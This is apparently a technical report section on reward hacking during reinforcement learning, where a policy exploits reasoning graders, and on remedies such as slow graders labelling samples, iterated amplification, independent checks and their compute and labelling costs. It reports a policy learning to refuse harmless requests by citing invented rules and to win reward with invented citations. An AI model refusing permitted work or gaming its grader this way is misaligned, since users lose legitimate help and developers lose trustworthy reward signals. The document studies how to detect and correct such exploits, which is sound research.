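Suppose a developer wants to retrain one of the reasoning graders after the policy trained against it learned to refuse harmless requests by citing invented rules. If gpt-oss-120b supplies the labels, most of them will favour the refusals, because it gave such outputs high marks. Retraining would teach the grader to keep rewarding the refusals. The same labels could even teach a different grader, which had given these refusals low scores, to reward them.

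More labels from the same judge wouldn't help. Adding GPT-4.1 as a second judge might not help either, because the policy also fooled GPT-4.1.

Narrower checks might work. A simpler model could check only whether the response contains the requested essay, and a text search could check whether the cited rule appears in the prompt. The developer would have to run the first check only on requests known to be harmless, since a proper refusal of a dangerous request would also fail it.

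### Slow graders that train fast ones

Developers can also combine thinking time with retraining. A slow grader that uses long reasoning, tools or several assistants labels a small sample of outputs. A fast grader trains on those labels and then scores everything the policy writes, so the slow grader only has to run on the sample.

This idea goes back to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which describes a method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, several copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model are better assistants, so with their help the person can answer harder questions in the next round.

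They tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to follow a chain of links between 64 numbers for up to 64 steps, which can be split into two shorter chains. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas training on the true answers took tens of millions of answers. A hand-written algorithm did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up real tasks such as judging an essay.

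Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, applied a similar idea to grading. Their method, recursive reward modelling, uses models trained on easier tasks to help a person evaluate a model learning a harder one. To judge a novel, for example, the person could rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop.

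Leike and colleagues point out that the assistants' tasks have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks the novel's originality, it can decline without the policy losing reward. They suggest having one model propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what is missing. They leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow from one generation of models to the next.

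Liu, Zeng and colleagues recently put parts of this idea into practice, running eight rounds of labelling and retraining. People with search tools and AI assistants labelled one set of comparisons. Several language models labelled a larger set by voting, with similar human-labelled comparisons in their prompts as examples. The team trained the fast reward models on the larger set. After automatic filtering expanded the data to 26 million comparisons, a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

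Careful labelling mattered more than quantity. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't improve on the first model, and labels from language models without human examples raised the score by only 0.1 points. But the comparisons came from existing datasets, so these results don't measure how well the reward models resist a policy that is exploiting them.

*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) used a trained critic during reinforcement learning to predict whether an idea for a machine-learning system would improve the system's results, which a developer would otherwise have to test by experiment. The critic's verdicts provided a useful reward even without any experiments during training, and combining more verdicts improved the policy on two tasks. The runs that varied the number of verdicts lasted only 40 steps, which may be too short for serious exploits to develop.

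### Which outputs the slow grader should label

A slow grader is more useful on cases that the fast one finds difficult. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimated how far each comparison was from the reward model's training data and sent the farthest ones to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test in which style is often a poor guide to quality.

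| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Least familiar comparisons | Random comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The benefit for policies was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a policy trained without DeepSeek-R1 had a win rate of 28.1%. Sending DeepSeek-R1 the least familiar 18% of comparisons during training raised the win rate to 29.8%, while sending it a similar number chosen at random raised the rate to 28.5%.

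Xu and colleagues used each slow verdict for only one policy update. They describe training the reward model on these verdicts as a natural next step, which would make their method a form of grader retraining. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) uses one model as both graders. The model gives a quick verdict and reasons at length only when its confidence is low. Both modes share the same weights, so the slow mode is less likely than a separate grader to catch mistakes in the quick verdicts.

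Uncertainty alone is a risky way to choose outputs, because a grader can be confidently wrong about an exploit. A developer could instead run each refresh like this:

1. Select outputs in three groups: the highest-scoring output for each prompt, the comparisons that the fast grader is least sure about, and a random sample. Pair each high-scoring output with one from an earlier policy, in case the exploit has spread to all current outputs.
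2. Have the slow grader label the pairs without seeing the fast grader's scores. Where possible, it should work out an answer or look up the facts before it reads the outputs.
3. Check a random part of those labels by a different method, such as a program, an expert with enough time, or a search for the cited sources. Take most of these from high-scoring outputs that the slow grader approved.
4. Correct the mistakes, then look for more outputs like the ones that caused them.
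5. Train the fast grader on the old and new labels together, and test it on checked pairs that it hasn't trained on.

In the fourth step, Liu, Zeng and colleagues take each human-labelled comparison that the reward model gets wrong and retrieve up to eight similar ones for labelling. For each comparison it gets right with confidence p, they retrieve 8(1 − p), rounded up. A correct verdict at 60% confidence therefore leads to four more comparisons, and a correct verdict at 90% leads to one.

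**How many labels to check.** If the slow grader mislabels a share r of outputs, the chance that n random checks find no mistake is (1 − r)ⁿ. Finding no mistakes in 60 checks is good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, and finding none in 300 is good evidence that it is below 1%. If mistakes are common, the developer needs more checks to measure the rate, roughly 250 to estimate a rate of about 20% to within five percentage points.

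These numbers apply to each group separately, since a large random sample can hide problems among the highest-scoring outputs. The mistakes are also worth reading, not just counting. A 4% error rate may be harmless if the mistakes have nothing in common, but if they all involve invented citations, the policy has an exploit that it can learn to use much more often.

A developer can reasonably pause retraining the fast grader once two consecutive rounds of independent checks find no new kind of mistake and the fast grader does well on the checked pairs. Agreement between the two graders is a poor reason to pause, because the fast grader was trained to agree with the slow one. The independent checks should continue for as long as the policy trains. If they show the slow grader approving more and more bad outputs, the developer should stop training the policy and find another source of labels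 for that kind of output.

### Inherited blind spots

A fast grader trained on a slow grader's labels may inherit the slow grader's blind spots, as the graders that imitated gpt-oss-120b seem to have done. Longer reasoning may prevent some mistakes in the labels, but the fast grader will still be trained on any that remain.

A different kind of check can catch some of these mistakes. Suppose the slow grader and a second check each miss 30% of exploits (an invented number). If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of exploits will get past both, but if the second check is a similar model that reads the same text, nearly 30% could.

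*VeriCUA* provides some evidence that a fast grader can surpass its teacher in this way. Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, wrote the first examples of how to inspect an agent's work, and Wang, Lu and colleagues kept only those whose verdicts matched the program's. They then trained the graders further on the program's labels. A 1-billion-parameter grader's agreement with the program rose from 50.5% to 71.6%, slightly above Kimi-K2.6's 69.6%.

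The method worked because a program could determine whether each task had succeeded. Programs can't check for many of the faults in open-ended writing, and a probe may not detect them either. Beigi and colleagues warn that the Auditor may miss failures that come from the preference data itself. For example, readers may prefer an essay that flatters their opinions. A model trained on such preferences may also score the essay highly, and a probe of that model may detect nothing unusual. Correcting the label would then require other evidence, such as a review by someone with different opinions.

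## What each remedy costs

A slow grader that labels a small sample is much cheaper to run than one that scores everything the policy writes. Developers pay for extra thinking on every output, but they pay for a refresh only once per round. Over a whole run, more thinking costs

N × t × p

where N is the number of outputs graded, t is the number of extra tokens per output, and p is the price per token. Refreshing costs

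k × (L + G + P)

where k is the number of refreshes, L is the cost of the labels for each one, G is the cost of retraining the grader, and P is the cost of any policy training that the developer has to repeat. If the policy carries on from where it stopped, P is zero.

### Thinking about every output

Liu and colleagues report enough detail to work out how many GPU hours their reasoning graders took. All the GPUs were Nvidia A100s, so a GPU hour here means one A100 running for one hour.

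| Part of the experiment | GPUs and time | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training a policy for 1,200 steps | 32 for 120 hours | 3,840 |
| Running the grader during those steps | 32 for 120 hours | 3,840 |
| Training the grader to imitate the judge | 8 for 20–30 hours | 160–240 |
| Training the grader by reinforcement learning | 32 for 20–40 hours | 640–1,280 |

The third row assumes two or three passes through the data at 10 hours each. The fourth assumes 100 to 200 steps at 20 hours per 100 steps.

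Running the grader took as much hardware as training the policy. Training the grader took 800 to 1,520 GPU hours, or 21% to 40% of the GPU hours spent running it, not counting the labels. A developer who reuses the grader for several policies trains it once but has to run it for each one.

The token formula gives a lower figure. The grader that reasoned at length wrote about 982 tokens per verdict and the briefest one wrote 43, so t is about 940. N is less certain, because Liu and colleagues give a batch size of 1,024 without making clear whether that means 1,024 outputs or 1,024 prompts with eight outputs each. Over 1,200 steps, the total would be 1.2 million outputs in the first case and 9.8 million in the second.

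Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimated in September 2026 that running open-weight models on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. At those rates, the extra thinking would cost $140 to $400 for the smaller number of outputs and $1,100 to $3,200 for the larger.

Ornn's estimate assumes the hardware is always fully used. A grader's GPUs may sit idle while the policy generates outputs, and they also have to process the text being graded. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the rental price of an H100, a newer and faster chip than the A100, at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, 3,840 GPU hours would cost about $9,000. Budgeting for the hardware a run will reserve is therefore safer than budgeting for the tokens the grader will generate.

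Comparing outputs in pairs takes much more compute than scoring them one at a time. Eight outputs need eight scores, but they form 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the grader sees each pair in both orders. Doubling the group to 16 outputs raises the number of pairs to 120. Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take 30 days instead of five, and they did not run larger pairwise experiments.

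### Retraining the grader and the policy

Retraining an ordinary reward model takes little compute by comparison. Bukharin and colleagues trained one with 8 billion parameters on 8 GPUs in 4 hours, or 32 GPU hours. Training a policy against it took 16 GPUs for 12 hours, or 192 GPU hours, so the ordinary pipeline took 224 GPU hours in total.

Adv-RM, which trains an attacker to find exploits before each repair, took 672 GPU hours. Each round used 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for the repaired reward model, so two rounds added 448 to the original 224. Adv-RM needs no human labels for the new pairs, but the attackers account for 86% of the added GPU hours.

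Repeating the policy's training can take more compute than everything else in a refresh. Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting the policy each round, because policies that had already overoptimised recovered poorly. Bukharin and colleagues report that ordinary training takes 32 GPU hours for a reward model and 192 for the policy. Suppose a developer uses four reward models in turn. If one policy run is divided between the four, the total is 4 × 32 + 192 = 320 GPU hours. If the policy restarts each time and trains for the full length, the total is 4 × (32 + 192) = 896 GPU hours, of which the three extra policy runs account for 576.

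Restarting training with each refreshed grader adds even more compute when the grader uses long reasoning, because it has to grade every repeated run too. By Liu and colleagues' figures, three restarts would add 3 × 7,680 = 23,040 GPU hours, while training three new graders would add 2,400 to 4,560.

A developer can save money by shortening the early rounds, since it will discard their policies anyway, but a short round may end before the policy learns the exploit. The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment seem to have learned their most effective tricks after 700 to 1,000 steps, so rounds of 300 steps would probably have missed them.

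Retraining a finished grader might also take less compute if it skips reinforcement learning and repeats only the imitation stage (160 to 240 GPU hours). Reinforcement learning used more than 70% of the GPU hours that Liu and colleagues spent on training a reasoning grader, and it mainly reduced the share of malformed verdicts from 5–10% to less than 1%. They did not test retraining without it, and the new grader might start to produce malformed verdicts again.

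**Pooling old and new data.** Training each new grader on all the comparisons so far means every round requires more training than the last. Wolf and colleagues collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. With pooling, one pass through the data covers 1,000 instructions in the first round, then 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, for a total of 10,000. Without pooling, the total is 4,000. They made five passes per round, which brings the totals to 50,000 with pooling and 20,000 without.

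Pooling, which retrains the grader each round on the comparisons from every round so far, requires nk(k + 1)/2 instruction-passes for k rounds of n instructions, instead of nk. After ten rounds, that would mean 5.5 times as much grader training, but no extra labels. Wolf and colleagues' whole four-round pipeline, including policy training, took about 35 hours on a single A100, so reusing old comparisons took little compute. With human labels, buying a comparison and using it in only one round would be wasteful.

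### Labels

Most of these experiments use a model as the labeller, which avoids paying for human labels, potentially the largest expense. The price of a human label depends mainly on how long the task takes and how much skill it requires. The table uses an invented rate of $40 an hour, including overheads, and the times from the study by Wen and colleagues described earlier. The last column is for 4,000 labels, the number Wolf and colleagues used over four rounds.

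| Task | Time per label | Cost per label | Cost of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an answer without reading the whole passage | 3 minutes | $2 | $8,000 |
| Test a program | 9.3 minutes | $6.20 | $24,800 |
| Read the whole passage | 15 minutes | $10 | $40,000 |

The cheapest labels may be poor value. Evaluators with three minutes per question were wrong more often than right about one trained policy's answers. The computation in Wolf and colleagues' four rounds comes to $82 at the H100 price, and these evaluators' labels would cost about 100 times as much.

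Labels from a model cost far less. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to score about 164,000 outputs for grader training. If it wrote about as much per verdict as the grader that was trained to imitate it, the job took around 160 million tokens, or $20 to $56 at Ornn's prices. However, its labels don't help with refusals based on invented rules, because it rated those refusals favorably.

### Waiting and upkeep

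Refreshes also take time. Retraining Liu and colleagues' reasoning grader from scratch would take 40 to 70 hours, compared with 120 hours for the whole policy run. The GPUs that normally run the grader could do the retraining, but the policy's 32 GPUs would be idle unless the developer had other work for them. That idle time would total 1,280 to 2,240 GPU hours, more than the retraining itself uses.

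Human labelling adds to the wait. Testing 1,000 programs at 9.3 minutes each takes 155 hours, or about two working days for ten people. The policy could keep training against the old grader in the meantime, but that would give it longer to exploit the grader. The labels would also describe outputs that the policy might no longer produce.

More thinking causes smaller delays throughout the run. If each update has to wait for every verdict, a single verdict that runs to the token limit can delay the update. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 4,096 tokens, about four times the average length of the reasoning.

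Extra thinking is easier to maintain than retraining. The developer needs a separate server for the grader and a way to handle verdicts that never finish, but can then mostly leave the system alone. Each retraining requires someone to sample outputs, collect and check labels, run the training, test the grader on old exploits and make sure its scores are on a usable scale. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, 40 hours of an engineer's time costs $4,000. Retraining the reasoning grader would cost $1,900 to $3,600 at $2.35 per GPU hour, so the staff time could easily cost more than the computing.

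Either remedy needs an independent measure of quality, which adds time. Scoring the policies with the gold-standard judge took Wolf and colleagues about 18 hours per four-round run, on top of the 35 hours for training.

### What happens as inference gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. It tracks the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill such as chess. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

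If the extra thinking in Liu and colleagues' experiment costs $3,200 today, it would cost about $250 in a year at the average rate of price decline and $680 at the slower rate. The slower rate may be a better guide for small graders, which don't depend on the newest level of performance. The extra thinking now costs as much as 1,600 of the cheapest human labels in the table, and in a year it would cost as much as 125 to 340 of them.

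These forecasts are rough. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one maths benchmark to 1,000-fold at some performance levels. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and none of their five benchmarks measures how well a model grades essays or resists exploitation.

The cost of running a fixed grader also doesn't fall nearly this fast. The benchmark figures compare different models, such as a small new model and an expensive older one with the same score. To get the full saving, a developer has to replace the grader with a newer model, which will make different mistakes and need its own tests. If the weights stay the same, the cost depends on hardware prices and on how efficiently the software runs the model. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost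 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a fall.

As inference gets cheaper, giving the grader more thinking time becomes more attractive compared with retraining it on new human labels, because human labor isn't getting cheaper as fast. The difference is smaller when a model supplies the labels, since those get cheaper too. Restarting the policy remains expensive in either case, although part of the expense is generating outputs, which is also inference and so gets cheaper too.

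Low prices don't make extra verdicts more useful, however. In the DeepSeek experiment described earlier, going from eight readings to 32 quadrupled the computation but raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Once extra readings add so little accuracy, a developer could use the savings to have a different model check the policy's best outputs.

### Thinking only when the grader is unsure

Developers can also save compute by reserving long reasoning for difficult cases. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* trains one model to do this when it compares two responses, A and B. The model's first token is its quick verdict. If it gives A a probability of 55% and B 45%, the gap is only 10 points, which suggests low confidence. A second measure is the total probability given to tokens other than A and B. The model reasons at length only if both measures show low confidence. The threshold for each measure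 is its average across quick verdicts that were correct in training.

The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 84.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 84.2% when it always reasoned and 77.6% when it never did. It wrote 22.5% fewer tokens than when it always reasoned, and took 19 seconds per comparison instead of 26. It wrote 39% fewer tokens on RewardBench but only 6% fewer on JudgeBench, a harder test.

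A 22.5% saving on the 3,840 GPU hours in Liu and colleagues' experiment would be about 860 hours, slightly more than the lowest estimate for training a new reasoning grader. The saving during policy training could well be smaller because a policy's attempts at the same prompt are often similar, so the grader may be unsure more often than on an ordinary benchmark. At JudgeBench's rate, the saving would be about 240 hours.

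The confidence check worked well on these benchmarks. Of the 1,523 wrong quick verdicts that long reasoning could correct, the model sent all but 64 for long reasoning. But the benchmarks were fixed sets of responses, and according to the paper, a confidently wrong verdict can skip the slower check.

This weakness matters more when a policy trains against the grader. Low confidence triggers long reasoning, which may catch an exploit, but an exploit that produces a confident quick verdict gets its full reward, so training favours it. The grader may use less compute as such an exploit spreads, because fewer comparisons trigger long reasoning. A sudden drop in compute is therefore worth investigating. The drop may not last, since the grader's confidence could fall again once both responses in most pairs contain the exploit.

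Rechecking a random sample of confident verdicts with long reasoning is a precaution that takes little extra compute. On the benchmarks, 39% of comparisons ended with a quick verdict, so rechecking one in twenty of those would add long reasoning to about 2% of all comparisons. If the long verdicts contradict the quick ones more often as training continues, the policy has probably learned to produce answers that the quick mode misgrades.

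With a grader that scores outputs one at a time, the developer could also require long reasoning for the highest-scoring output in each group. For groups of eight, this would take about an eighth of the computation needed to reason about every output, or 480 GPU hours in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Neither precaution helps if the grader still rates the exploit too highly after long reasoning, so a different model or a person should do some of the rechecks.
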